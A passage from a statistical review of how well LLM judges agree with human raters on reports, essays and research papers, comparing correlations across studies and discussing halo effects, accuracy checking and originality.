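Finally, twenty reports can shift an opinion that the organisation already had, and Bayes' rule can be used to calculate by how much. Suppose that, before the check, the organisation expects a correlation of about 0.50, the average that Bavaresco and colleagues found for GPT-4o on graded ratings. Their results varied a lot between datasets, so the organisation uses a standard deviation of 0.30 in z units. This prior is centred on z = 0.549 and has a 95% range from −0.04 to 0.81 in correlation units.

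The update is an average of the prior and the new result, with each weighted by the inverse of its squared standard error. The prior has a weight of 1 / 0.30² = 11.1 and the twenty reports have a weight of 17:

$$z_{\text{updated}} = \frac{11.1 \times 0.549 + 17 \times 0.424}{11.1 + 17} = 0.473$$

The new standard deviation is 1 / √28.1 = 0.189. Converted back to a correlation, the best estimate is 0.44, with a 95% range from 0.10 to 0.69. The probability that the judge is at least as good as another human rater, with a correlation of 0.52 or more, dropped from 46% to 29%. The probability that its correlation is below 0.20 dropped from 12% to 8%.

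A more sceptical colleague might start from an expected correlation of 0.20, with the same standard deviation. After the same twenty reports, the colleague would estimate the correlation at 0.32 and give the judge a 10% chance of matching a human rater. The two would still disagree about whether the judge is worth using. With 100 reports and the same observed correlation, their estimates would be 0.41 and 0.38.

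## What studies of reports, essays and papers have found

Most checks of LLM judges use short answers or summaries, which people can rate in a minute or two. Fewer compare a judge with people on whole papers, essays or research reports. The main correlations between judge and human ratings range from 0.17 to 0.83 (see the table near the end of this section), so the running example's 0.40 is not unusual. Much of the spread comes from factors other than the judge, such as how many people rated each text and how much the texts differed in quality.

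### Order and scale in reviews of working papers

The closest match to the running example is *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026). It used reviews from The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate economics and social-science papers and publishes the results. Each reviewer gives a paper an overall score from 0 to 100, which is its percentile among all the serious research in that area that the reviewer has seen in the last three years. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro received the same guidelines and the PDF of each paper in a single prompt. It had to write an assessment of about 1,000 words before giving any scores, and it scored each paper once.

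The comparison covers 45 papers with an average of 1.9 reviewers each. The human figures come from the 37 papers that had at least two reviewers.

| Measure | GPT-5 Pro and the reviewers' average | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Spearman, adjusted to a single reviewer | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Pearson | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Mean absolute error (points) | 10.3 | 11.0 |

The adjustment uses the Spearman-Brown formula to remove the advantage the judge gets from being compared with an average. GPT-5 Pro then ranks the papers about as well as one more reviewer would, as measured by Spearman's coefficient. It does much worse on Pearson's coefficient, which the same adjustment would lower from 0.34 to 0.30, about half the human figure.

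The likely reason is that the judge misjudges the papers that reviewers found very good or very bad. Klotzbücher and colleagues describe this as central compression. Uniform compression wouldn't lower the Pearson correlation, so the errors must be uneven. In the study's plots, the judge's scores stay fairly close to the reviewers' averages between 40 and 80 and stray further at the extremes. The sizes of the errors also suggest that they are uneven. The root mean square error, which gives large errors more weight, is 15.4 points. If the errors followed a bell curve, with the judge's bias of 6.4 points, the mean absolute error would be about 12.3 points. It is actually 10.3, which means that most errors are relatively small and a few are very large.

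A single extreme paper can change the Pearson correlation much more than the Spearman correlation. Suppose a judge correlates at 0.40 with the panel on 44 papers, and the panel scores a 45th paper three standard deviations below the rest. If the judge does the same, the Pearson correlation rises to 0.50. If the judge gives that paper an average score, it falls to 0.37. The Spearman correlation differs by only about 0.05 between the two cases. The human reviewers have a higher Pearson than Spearman correlation, the opposite of GPT-5 Pro. This would be expected if the reviewers agreed about a few very weak papers but agreed less about the order of the others.

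The Spearman figures give some support for using the judge to decide the order in which to read competent papers, but the Pearson figures cast doubt on using it to catch the worst ones. The judge also scores papers 6.4 points higher than the reviewers on average, so any pass mark would need to account for the difference.

These comparisons are all imprecise. The 95% interval for the Spearman correlation is 0.26 to 0.70 for the judge and 0.13 to 0.66 for two reviewers. For the Pearson correlation, Fisher's method gives intervals of 0.05 to 0.58 for the judge and 0.29 to 0.75 for the reviewers, and the difference between the two correlations is not significant (p is about 0.2, treating them as independent). The human Spearman correlation also drops from 0.43 to 0.38 when every pair of reviewers is counted separately, including the three pairs for a paper with three reviewers.

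An earlier version of the same project, which also used GPT-5 Pro and Unjournal reviews, found better agreement (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025, *Public Research Evaluation*).

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 40 | 45 |
| Spearman | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Pearson | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Average score from reviewers | 74 | 74 |
| Average score from GPT-5 Pro | 85 | 81 |
| Mean absolute error (points) | 12.6 | 10.3 |

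The later judge came closer to the reviewers' scores but did worse at putting the papers in order. Neither version of the paper explains the drop in Spearman's coefficient. The five extra papers are probably not the whole reason. If the 45 papers include the original 40, and the judge had ranked the five new ones at random, the coefficient would have fallen only to about 0.60. The prompt also changed, from asking for a short rationale in 2025 to asking for the long assessment before the scores in 2026. Both versions used a single run per paper, so some of the difference may be noise in the judge's scores. The interval for the 2025 coefficient, 0.43 to 0.82, includes the 2026 coefficient of 0.52.

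The 2025 version also describes a paper mapping where forests could regrow, which reviewers scored 50 on average and GPT-5 Pro scored 94. Both reviewers had noticed that the paper's statistical model used data that could already contain the outcome it was meant to predict. In its short rationale, GPT-5 Pro praised the modelling. When the researchers asked it in a separate chat to look for methodological errors, it found the same problem, which the scoring prompt hadn't led it to look for.

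The 45 papers are not a random sample of research. The Unjournal picks papers it considers important, and few of them are bad. Its reviews are also public, and Klotzbücher and colleagues say they can't rule out that GPT-5 Pro's training data included fragments of the papers or of discussions about them.

### Expert guidance and checklists for research reports

An LLM judge may do better if told what a good report on the topic should contain. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DEER* on reports by AI systems that search for sources and write up what they find. Two experts in the relevant subject rated each of 45 reports. Five LLMs then judged the reports with four sets of instructions, each adding to the one before. The table gives averages over the five judges. The last column shows how well the judges agreed with one another, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

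| Instructions to the judge | Pearson | Spearman | Pairwise agreement | Alpha among judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impression | 0.63 | 0.59 | 68% | 0.46 |
| Plus broad dimensions | 0.66 | 0.62 | 77% | 0.32 |
| Plus 101 detailed criteria | 0.64 | 0.59 | 76% | 0.33 |
| Plus expert guidance for the task | 0.73 | 0.71 | 84% | 0.55 |
| Two human experts | 0.81 | 0.74 | 79% | |

Adding the 101 criteria, which were the same for every report, did not improve the correlation. Adding guidance specific to each task raised the average Pearson correlation by 0.09. For each task, an expert listed the points that an adequate report should cover, as statements that a judge could check against the text, and a second expert reviewed the list.

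Most of that gain may have come from the weaker judges. When the five judges gave only an overall impression, their correlations had a standard deviation of 0.16, so a judge one standard deviation above the average had a correlation of 0.79. With expert guidance, the standard deviation was 0.06, and a judge one standard deviation above the average was again at 0.79. An organisation that already has a good judge might therefore gain little. Guidance also takes expert time for every new topic, so it makes more sense when dozens of reports answer the same question than when each report answers a different one.

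The judges remained below the human baseline, and by more than the table suggests. The baseline of 0.81 is the correlation between two individual experts. If the judges' scores were compared with the average of both experts, the equivalent baseline would be a third expert's correlation with that average, which would be about 0.85.

The judges with guidance had higher pairwise agreement than the experts (84% against 79%), even though their correlation was lower (0.73 against 0.81). Under the normal model, those correlations imply pairwise agreement of 76% for the judges and 80% for the experts. The experts' figure is close to this, but the judges' is surprisingly high, which ties or the choice of pairs may explain. The two correlations are a safer basis for comparing the judges with the experts.

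*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a checklist instead of asking the LLM judge for an overall score. For each research question, software builds a tree of related Wikipedia topics and turns each link in the tree into a checklist item, which gives about 300 items per question. Gemini 2.5 Pro decides whether a report covers each item. A formula combines the answers into a score for breadth and a score for depth. The overall score is the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product).

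To test the formula, three experts rated 72 reports from 1 to 10 for breadth, depth and overall quality. Six AI systems had written the reports, each answering the same 12 questions. Within each question, the formula's overall score had an average Spearman correlation of 0.83 with the experts' average. The simple share of items covered used the same Gemini verdicts but had a correlation of only 0.60, so the difference came from how the verdicts were combined.

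The average correlation of 0.83 is impressive because differences between topics can't have inflated it. But each of the 12 correlations comes from only six reports, and swapping two neighbours in a ranking of six lowers Spearman's coefficient by 0.06. Treating the 12 questions as independent gives a rough interval of 0.67 to 0.92 for the average, but they aren't fully independent, because the same six systems wrote all the reports. If one system usually writes more thorough reports than another, that difference raises the correlation for every question.

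The result may also depend on how the experts understood overall quality. They rated it along with breadth and depth, which probably encouraged them to treat quality as coverage, even though a report can cover 300 facts and still be badly argued. Huang and colleagues also compared several formulas on the same 72 reports, so if the experts' ratings influenced which one they chose, the figure for that formula is somewhat too high. The comparison also has no human baseline.

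### Agreement with large panels

A large panel has a much steadier average than two or three raters, and two studies with large panels found correlations above 0.70. One is an informal experiment by the blogger philosophybear, in *I've Solved Content Discovery! Conditions May Apply*. It used 57 essays of up to 8,000 words from a review contest on the blog Astral Codex Ten, where readers had rated the entries. Two Anthropic models, the small Claude Haiku and the larger Claude Opus, scored the essays from 0 to 10.

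The two models read the essays in pairs, so they had something to compare each one with, but gave each essay its own score. Each essay was paired with ten others, appearing first in five pairs and second in five, which cancelled any advantage of being read first. The average of the two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the readers' ranking. Four of the five finalists were in the models' top five, and the other ranked 19th.

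The blogger didn't have the exact rank of every essay, so the 0.76 is an estimate from a statistical model that allows for such gaps. The 20 lowest essays, for instance, were known only to rank below all the others. Treating the ranks as exact gives an interval of 0.60 to 0.86, and the true interval is wider. The blogger also changed the method along the way, first trying forced choices between two essays, then switching to scores, adding Opus after seeing good results from Haiku, and averaging the two models' scores. Each step was sensible, but choices made after seeing results tend to raise the final figure.

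The correction for noise in the readers' ratings also looks too large. The blogger assumed about 32 readers per essay and a reliability of 0.50 for one reader, and got a corrected correlation of 0.80. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of 32 such readers has a reliability of 0.97, which gives a corrected correlation of 0.77. A correlation of 0.80 would fit a single-reader reliability of about 0.25. The choice of reliability hardly changes the correlation, but it greatly changes how the models compare with people. The models' scores are as accurate as the average of about five readers if one reader's reliability is 0.25, and as the average of one or two if it is 0.50.

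Faulty essay files nearly ruined the experiment. When the blogger asked Opus to defend a low score, the file proved to contain four essays joined together. Fourteen of the texts had merged or missing parts, including all the essays on which the models and the readers had disagreed most. The blogger repaired the files and ran those essays again. Any check of a judge should include opening the files it received, starting with the reports that produced the largest disagreements.

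The other study had a larger panel than most but very few texts. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) asked 16 managers to rate Gemini 2.5 Pro's recommendations in ten business scenarios. Each recommendation was a short text with a decision, a justification and ideas for carrying it out. The managers and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored four dimensions from 1 to 5 but did not score overall quality separately. Across all 40 combinations of scenario and dimension, the judge's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the managers' average scores.

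Any two managers' scores had an average correlation of only 0.16, and the paper concludes that the judge follows the expert consensus better than one expert follows another. That comparison is unfair to the managers, because the judge's scores were correlated with the average of 16 people. Another manager's scores would have an expected correlation of about 0.34 with that average, and the judge's correlation was still twice as high. Taken at face value, the judge's scores would be as informative as the average of 11 managers.

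Ten texts are too few to support such a strong claim. The four scores for each recommendation are related, so the 40 observations give less information than 40 separate texts would. If they are worth only ten independent observations, the interval around 0.72 runs from 0.07 to 0.94. The managers gave nearly everything a high score, averaging 4.6 out of 5, while the judge averaged 3.5. Only 57.5% of the judge's scores were within one point of the managers' average. The judge might rank recommendations well, but with a pass mark of 4 it would reject many that the managers liked.

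### The same judge on different tasks

Agreement can vary widely even when the judge and the method stay the same. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, which reported the average correlation of 0.30 mentioned earlier, used GPT-5 to score 54 submissions on each of three tasks. Three people from the researchers' lab rated the same submissions. The last column of the table shows the expected correlation between another human rater and the average of three human raters.

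| Task | GPT-5 and three raters' average | Two raters | Another rater, expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recreating a target image | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Writing to an employer | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Inventing funny acronyms | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

The first two columns both average about 0.30, so the paper concludes that the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. The fairer baseline averages 0.41. By that comparison, the judge agrees with people better than a human does on the images, but less than half as well on the other two tasks.

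The messages to an employer are the only prose longer than a phrase, and they are the most relevant result for rating reports. The correlation was 0.17, with an interval of −0.10 to 0.42, so GPT-5's scores might have been unrelated to the raters' scores. The correlation may be low partly because GPT-5's prompt contained the job advertisement and the rules of the task, while the raters saw only the message. A judge that rewards a message for answering the advertisement will disagree with people who haven't read it. The correlation was significantly higher (p ≈ 0.02) for the images, where both GPT-5 and the raters could see the target.

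Agreement also varies widely across a much larger set of studies on school and university essays. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, reviewed 65 studies that had appeared by August 2025. Weighted kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.97 in the 38 studies for which they recorded it, and many values were below 0.70, a minimum that test developers have recommended for automated essay scoring. Correlations, recorded for another 22 studies, ranged from 0.05 to 0.91, with many between 0.50 and 0.80.

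Agreement sometimes varied nearly as much within a single study as across studies. One study found kappas from 0.03 to 0.59 for different combinations of model, prompt and dataset. Another found correlations from 0.05 to 0.83 for different models on the same kind of task. Some studies published all their results and others only the best one. The review gives no overall average, since that would have mixed typical results with the luckiest ones.

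In the review, agreement tended to be higher with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, with detailed rubrics and example essays, and on well-known public datasets. These are impressions from comparing studies that differ in many other ways. For example, public datasets may be in the models' training data. In 31 of the 65 studies, the students were writing in a second language, and their mistakes in grammar and vocabulary may give a judge clearer signals than a set of competent reports would. Most of the studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which are now several generations old.

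### When people repeat the human evaluation

All these studies compare a judge with one set of human ratings. *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025) examines three published human evaluations of text-writing systems, each with three sets of ratings. One set came from the original evaluation, and the other two came from separate teams that each repeated it as exactly as they could. In every case, one repeat agreed strongly with the original and the other did not.

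In the first case, people ranked explanations of fact-checks by how well they covered the important points. The systems' average ranks had a correlation with the original of 1.00 in the first repeat and −0.54 in the second. Huidrom and Belz then gave the same task to three groups of open-weight LLMs (models that anyone can download). The groups' correlations ranged from 0.84 to 0.99 with the original and from −0.66 to 0.01 with the second repeat.

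The second case, on summaries of meetings, was similar. The original, one repeat and nine groups of LLMs all correlated with one another at 0.89 or more, but the other repeat had correlations near zero with all of them. In the third case, on summaries of basketball games, one repeat ranked a simple template-based system best, although the original had ranked it last.

An organisation that had only the outlying repeat would have rejected a judge that matched the original almost perfectly. Confidence intervals don't cover this risk, because they account for a different sample of reports but not for a different team that recruits other raters or handles the data differently.

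Huidrom and Belz suggest using LLMs to decide which of two conflicting human evaluations to trust, provided the LLMs agree strongly with one another and with one of the evaluations. Such agreement seems a good reason to re-examine the other evaluation, but weak evidence that it is wrong, because LLMs tend to make the same mistakes, as Kohli's nine judges did. The first case also compared only three systems, which can be ranked in six ways, so a random ranking would match the original one time in six.

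### The results side by side

The table below presents the main results in comparable terms. The last column estimates how well another human rater would have agreed with the same average. It uses the Spearman-Brown formula and the published agreement between pairs of raters, except for the essay contest, where it uses the two assumed reliabilities of 0.25 and 0.50.

| Study | Texts | Raters per text | Judge | Correlation | 95% interval | Another human |
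|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klotzbücher and colleagues, Spearman | 45 papers | 1.9 | GPT-5 Pro | 0.52 | 0.26 to 0.70 | 0.51 |
| The same, Pearson | 45 papers | 1.9 | GPT-5 Pro | 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Han and colleagues (*DEER*), overall impression | 45 reports | 2 | Average of five LLMs | 0.63 | 0.41 to 0.78 | 0.85 |
| The same, expert guidance | 45 reports | 2 | Average of five LLMs | 0.73 | 0.56 to 0.84 | 0.85 |
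| Huang and colleagues, within topic | 72 reports | 3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro with checklist | 0.83 | 0.67 to 0.92 | – |
| philosophybear | 57 essays | About 32 | Claude Haiku and Opus | 0.76 | 0.60 to 0.86 | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| Ozturk Birim and colleagues | 10 recommendations | 16 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.07 to 0.94 | 0.34 |
| *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, messages | 54 messages | 3 | GPT-5 | 0.17 | −0.10 to 0.42 | 0.39 |
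| Running example | 20 reports | 3 | – | 0.40 | −0.05 to 0.72 | 0.52 |

The *DEER* intervals apply to a single judge with the average correlation. Several of the others are rough for the reasons already given.

A high correlation doesn't mean that the judge did well compared with people. The *DEER* judges reached 0.73 with expert guidance but still did clearly worse than a human expert. GPT-5 Pro reached only 0.52 on the working papers but ranked them about as well as another reviewer. The running example's interval overlaps every other interval in the table, so its twenty reports can't show which of these judges the organisation's own judge resembles.

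### Why the correlations differ

The number of raters explains part of the spread. If the figures for the 16 managers are right, the same judge would be expected to correlate at 0.72 with the average of all 16, 0.50 with the average of three and 0.33 with a single manager. The 0.76 from the essay contest is therefore less remarkable than it looks next to the 0.52 from the working papers, because many of the working-paper averages came from two people and some scores from only one.

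The range of quality may matter even more. The experts in *DEER* correlated with each other at 0.81, compared with 0.40 for the raters in the running example. If individual raters are equally noisy in both, the real differences in quality between the *DEER* reports have about six times the variance. With errors of the same size as before, the running example's judge would then correlate at about 0.77 with the average of two experts, which is higher than the *DEER* judges did. Some of the experts' extra agreement probably came from their knowledge of the subject rather than a wider range of reports, so the real figure would be lower. If their knowledge explained all of the extra agreement, the figure would be 0.46.

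The best evidence on how instructions affect agreement comes from *DEER*, which changed the instructions while keeping the reports, experts and judges the same. Lists of what a report on the topic should contain improved agreement, but a long general rubric did not. Weaker evidence from the essay contest suggests that describing the audience may help. When the blogger asked Opus to write a short assessment and then predict how the blog's readers would vote, its predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with the readers' ranking. The difference from Opus's ordinary quality scores was not significant (p = 0.1), and the prompt changed in two ways at once. The predictions were also more biased than the ordinary scores toward essays on stereotypically masculine subjects, a preference the readers' ranking did not show.

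The task limits how well an LLM can judge, and better instructions may not remove that limit. GPT-5 did well when it could compare an image with a target and badly when it had to judge persuasive or funny writing. Reports probably fall in between, since readers can check their facts and coverage but judge their style and argument partly by taste.

Models also differ in how well they agree with people, but size and price don't reliably predict which will agree best. In the essay contest, the small Haiku was slightly more accurate than the larger Opus, and averaging the two worked better than using either alone. Among the six models that Klotzbücher and colleagues tested, those designed to reason at length did better than the lightweight ones. On the investment reports, one leading model agreed with the experts far less than two others did.

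Most of these judges are also older models. Huang and colleagues published in October 2026 but used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was released in 2025, as were GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The strongest models of late 2026 may agree with people better, especially when judging requires noticing errors in a specialist argument, but the reliability of the human ratings will still limit agreement.

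## Qualities a judge may miss or overweight

A correlation between overall scores doesn't show which qualities affected the judge's scores. Suppose the twenty reports differ only in fluency and accuracy. Ten are fluent and ten are clumsy, and five in each group contain serious factual errors. The panel considers both qualities and gives accuracy more weight. The judge's overall scores depend only on fluency, and it gives each report the same score for accuracy as for overall quality.

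| Five reports of each kind | Panel, overall | Judge, overall | Panel, accuracy | Judge, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent and accurate | 7.4 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Fluent with errors | 5.8 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Clumsy but accurate | 6.2 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Clumsy with errors | 4.6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The judge's and the panel's overall scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.60, but their accuracy scores have a correlation of zero. Fluency moves the panel's overall score up or down by 0.6 points and accuracy moves it by 0.8, so fluency accounts for 36% of the variance in that score. The square root of 0.36 gives the correlation of 0.60. This judge would beat the one in the running example on the usual check, even though it scores every fluent report with errors above every clumsy, accurate one.

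Separate accuracy scores don't always reveal the problem, because good writers are often careful researchers too. If eight of the ten fluent reports were accurate and only two of the ten clumsy ones were, the same judge's accuracy scores would correlate at 0.60 with the panel's, even though the judge hadn't checked any facts.

### One impression behind several scores

A halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression of something influences the scores they give its separate qualities. Edward Thorndike described it in 1920 in people's ratings of other people. It is hard to measure because good reports tend to be good in several ways at once, so some correlation between the scores would exist without it.

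In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tried to separate halo, the effect of a judge's overall impression on its scores for specific dimensions, from the essays' actual quality. Twelve LLMs scored 977 practice essays for a Brazilian school exam on five dimensions. Sunkavalli subtracted from each score the part predicted by the essay's general quality, the judge's strictness and the dimension's difficulty, then correlated the remainders between dimensions. The average correlation was 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 among the judges. Human raters of a different set of essays had values between 0 and 0.26, so the LLMs seemed to show at least as much halo as people.

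That comparison did not hold when LLMs and human raters scored the same English essays on the same dimensions. The LLMs' median halo was 0.19 on one set of essays and 0.37 on another, while the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. Sunkavalli considers the question open because the measure depends heavily on which raters are included. For now, there is no good evidence that LLM judges show more halo than trained human raters.

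The usual remedy for the halo effect is to ask the judge to score one dimension at a time. In Sunkavalli's test of six cheap models, scoring each dimension in a separate call cut the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls as its main method for the same reason.

An LLM judge may rank reports almost identically on every dimension, even when it judges each dimension in a separate call. In *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 105 researchers compared pairs of literature reviews, written by people or by one of nine AI systems, and picked a winner on coverage, support for claims, structure, research suggestions and overall utility. A Qwen3 model then judged 500 of the comparisons, one dimension at a time. Its ranking of the ten sources was identical on four of the five dimensions, and on the fifth only two neighbours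 swapped places. The researchers' rankings varied more. For example, they ranked Grok 4 fifth for coverage and eighth for structure.

A judge can also get a respectable correlation with human scores from fluency alone. *Evaluating the Evaluator*, by Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, compared LLM judges from 2024 and earlier with perplexity, a much cruder measure of how unpredictable a text's wording is to a model. Perplexity is computed without a prompt, a rubric or a verdict from the model. On dimensions of textual quality, such as fluency, it had a correlation of 0.51 with human scores, compared with 0.44 when the models were prompted for a score. On step-by-step reasoning, perplexity reached only 0.16, while prompting with a full rubric reached 0.39. People evidently gave higher scores for textual quality when the wording was more predictable.

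### When the human raters disagree too

A low correlation on one dimension may mean that the judge misses something, or that the human raters disagree with each other. Klotzbücher and colleagues compared GPT-5 Pro's scores with human reviews of economics and social-science papers, and their data include examples of both. The last column is adjusted with the Spearman-Brown formula, so it is the fair one to compare with the first.

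| Criterion | Two reviewers | GPT-5 Pro and reviewers' average | GPT-5 Pro and one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Claims and evidence | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Methods | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Logic and communication | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Advancing knowledge | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Global relevance | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Open science | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The reviewers' scores for open science, which covers things like sharing data and code, were unrelated to one another (a correlation of −0.03), so no judge could have agreed well with them. The judge's low correlation with the reviewers (0.13) therefore doesn't show that it assessed open science badly. The judge also scored papers 17 points lower than the reviewers did on this criterion, which needs an explanation but isn't evidence that it ranks the papers in the wrong order.

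On methods, the judge agreed with a reviewer at least as well as a second reviewer did. On claims and evidence, it agreed slightly less well than a second reviewer did, and here the reviewers agreed with each other enough to make the comparison informative. With only 37 to 45 papers, each figure has a margin of error of about ±0.3, so none of these differences is reliable. The judge's correlation on methods (0.54) is also close to its overall correlation (0.52), so its methods scores may reflect little more than its general impression of the paper.

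*LitReview Arena* shows the same contrast. Two experts agreed on overall utility 86% of the time, but the judge agreed with experts only 61% of the time, so it missed something the experts could see. On support for claims, two experts agreed 56% of the time and the judge agreed with them 55% of the time. The figures are only roughly comparable, because the judge got half credit whenever the experts chose neither draft as the winner. Still, the judge's low score on claim support is due more to the task than to the judge, since the experts agreed with each other about as rarely.

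An organisation should calculate the reliability of the human panel's scores on each dimension before it looks at the LLM judge's scores. If three raters' scores for originality have a reliability near zero, the organisation needs to define originality better before it assesses the judge on it.

### Accuracy and support by sources

A judge can't detect a false figure in an otherwise good sentence without prior knowledge of the correct figure or a way to look it up.

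*No Free Labels* (2025) tested LLM judges with finance questions and 1,200 human-labelled answers. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, judges did poorly on questions they couldn't answer themselves. Giving them a correct answer written by a person greatly improved their agreement with the human labels and made them favour their own answers less. Newer models can answer more questions, so the problem should shrink for common knowledge, but it will remain for anything the model can't know, such as last month's sales or what an interviewee said.

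Judges can score accuracy well when given suitable reference material. In *FinLFQA* (2025), GPT-4o received the financial reports behind each question and the correct answer. On 50 examples, its accuracy scores correlated at 0.81 with those of two annotators with finance backgrounds. The correlation was lower, at 0.63 (interval 0.43 to 0.77), for whether the evidence supported the answer. Checking a citation is harder than comparing an answer with a key, because a source can be real and relevant without supporting the claim.

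Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind2Report*, tested both kinds of checking on commercial reports, such as market assessments. Financial analysts rated 50 reports overall and on quality, reliability and coverage. The table gives the Spearman correlations between these ratings and several automatic metrics. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the scores for structure, unsupported claims and consistency, and formulas produced most of the others.

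| Metric | Quality | Reliability | Coverage | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to experts' key points | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Structure (LLM) | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Unsupported claims (LLM) | −0.41 | −0.83 | −0.26 | −0.69 |
| Consistency (LLM) | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Breadth of sources | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Average rank on all metrics | −0.82 | −0.81 | −0.75 | −0.92 |

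The negative correlations are expected, since more unsupported claims and a higher rank number both mean a worse report. Each separate metric correlates most strongly with the dimension it is supposed to measure. If the judge had relied on one general impression, each metric would have correlated about equally with every dimension, as the average rank does. The check for unsupported claims compared each claim with its cited source, which probably explains why it matched the analysts' view of reliability so well. The table has no human baseline, so it doesn't show whether another analyst would have done better.

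LLM judges that check whether a report covers the right topics can miss wrong or missing figures. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compared 121 humanitarian situation reports from organisations such as the UN with 261 that LLMs had written from social media posts about the same five disasters. LLM judges marked whether each report contained 15 types of information, such as casualties, shelter and funding. For Cyclone Idai, one judge gave the best group of machine-written reports nearly the same completeness score (0.827) as the professional reports (0.821). Yet across the three main disasters, the machine-written reports contained only 5% to 11% of the figures in the official reports from the same day. They otherwise gave wrong figures or none, largely because the official figures had never appeared in the posts.

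Kumar also had Gemini 3.7 Flash rate each machine-written report from 1 to 10 for usefulness, clarity, organisation and credibility, as an ordinary quality judge would. This score correlated with completeness at 0.25 for Cyclone Idai and negatively for the two main hurricanes, though none of these correlations was significant after correction for multiple tests. A judge chosen for its results on the first disaster could have failed to track completeness on the next.

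The study also compared the judges with one person, Kumar, who labelled 100 items without seeing the judges' answers. GPT-5.6 Luna's agreement with Kumar was a kappa of 0.76 on items from professional reports and 0.47 on items from machine-written ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash's fell less, from 0.86 to 0.73. With about 50 items of each kind, Luna's drop could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.1), but it is still a good reason to validate a judge on machine-written reports before using it on them.

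Another error arose because Kumar's program gave the judges only the first 20,000 characters of each report, and 56 of the 100 professional reports on the main disasters were longer than that. When Gemini scored 12 of these again in full, their average completeness score rose by 0.056, about nine times the machine-written reports' lead on Cyclone Idai.

### Depth and soundness of analysis

A judge may miss that a report with correct facts draws conclusions that don't follow, as GPT-5 Pro did when it praised the flawed statistical model in the forest paper. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), three language models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. An LLM's grades for their answers differed substantially from the examining committee's.

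*LitReview Arena* appears to show the same weakness. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the judge does moderately well on coverage and worse on structure and research suggestions, where a rater must judge how well a review makes sense of its field. The Spearman correlations between the judge's and the experts' rankings of the ten sources were 0.55 for coverage, 0.47 for structure and 0.43 for research suggestions.

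However, the published ratings suggest a different explanation, which is that the judge badly underrated human writing but had little trouble telling which AI system organised a review best. The experts ranked the human drafts first on every dimension, while the judge ranked them eighth of the ten sources. When the human drafts are excluded, the correlation between the judge's and the experts' rankings of the nine AI systems is 0.98 for structure, 0.97 for research suggestions and 0.78 for coverage. These recalculated figures are approximate, since the same method gives 0.65 for structure on all ten sources, where the paper reports 0.47. They are also based on averages over many drafts. On single comparisons, the judge matched the experts only about 60% of the time.

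An LLM judge can agree much more closely with human experts when it is given criteria written for the task. *FrontierFinance* (2026) tested AI agents on tasks such as building financial models. Without a rubric, the LLM judge's scores correlated at 0.20 with those of human experts. With a detailed rubric for the task, the correlation was 0.62, though the judge still scored the agents' work too generously. Similarly, in *DEER*, expert guidance on each topic helped, but a long general checklist didn't. A judge seems better at checking whether an analysis contains the steps an expert has listed than at working out which steps it needs.

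### Originality

A rater has to know a field's existing ideas to recognise a new one. An LLM judge has been trained on more text than any reviewer has read, but it may not know the field's most recent work, and it can mistake unusual wording for a new idea. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites three 2026 studies in which LLM judges disagreed with experts about novelty, did worse than experts at comparing ideas, and rated unsound ideas as sound.

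In *IdeaTaste*, experts compared research proposals by LLMs with papers that people published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in how likely the experts thought they were to succeed. A judge that relies on presentation would therefore be using the quality on which the two differed least.

Some evidence favours judges, though it is weaker. On "advancing knowledge", GPT-5 Pro agreed with a single reviewer more (0.36) than two reviewers agreed with each other (0.18), so people aren't a reliable standard for originality either.

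Zhao and colleagues improved their judge by giving it similar comparisons that experts had already decided, and examples of research gaps that experts had pointed out in human drafts. Its correlation with the experts on research suggestions rose from 0.43 to 0.84. An organisation could similarly give the judge its earlier reports on the topic and ask what the new one adds.

### Prose style and voice

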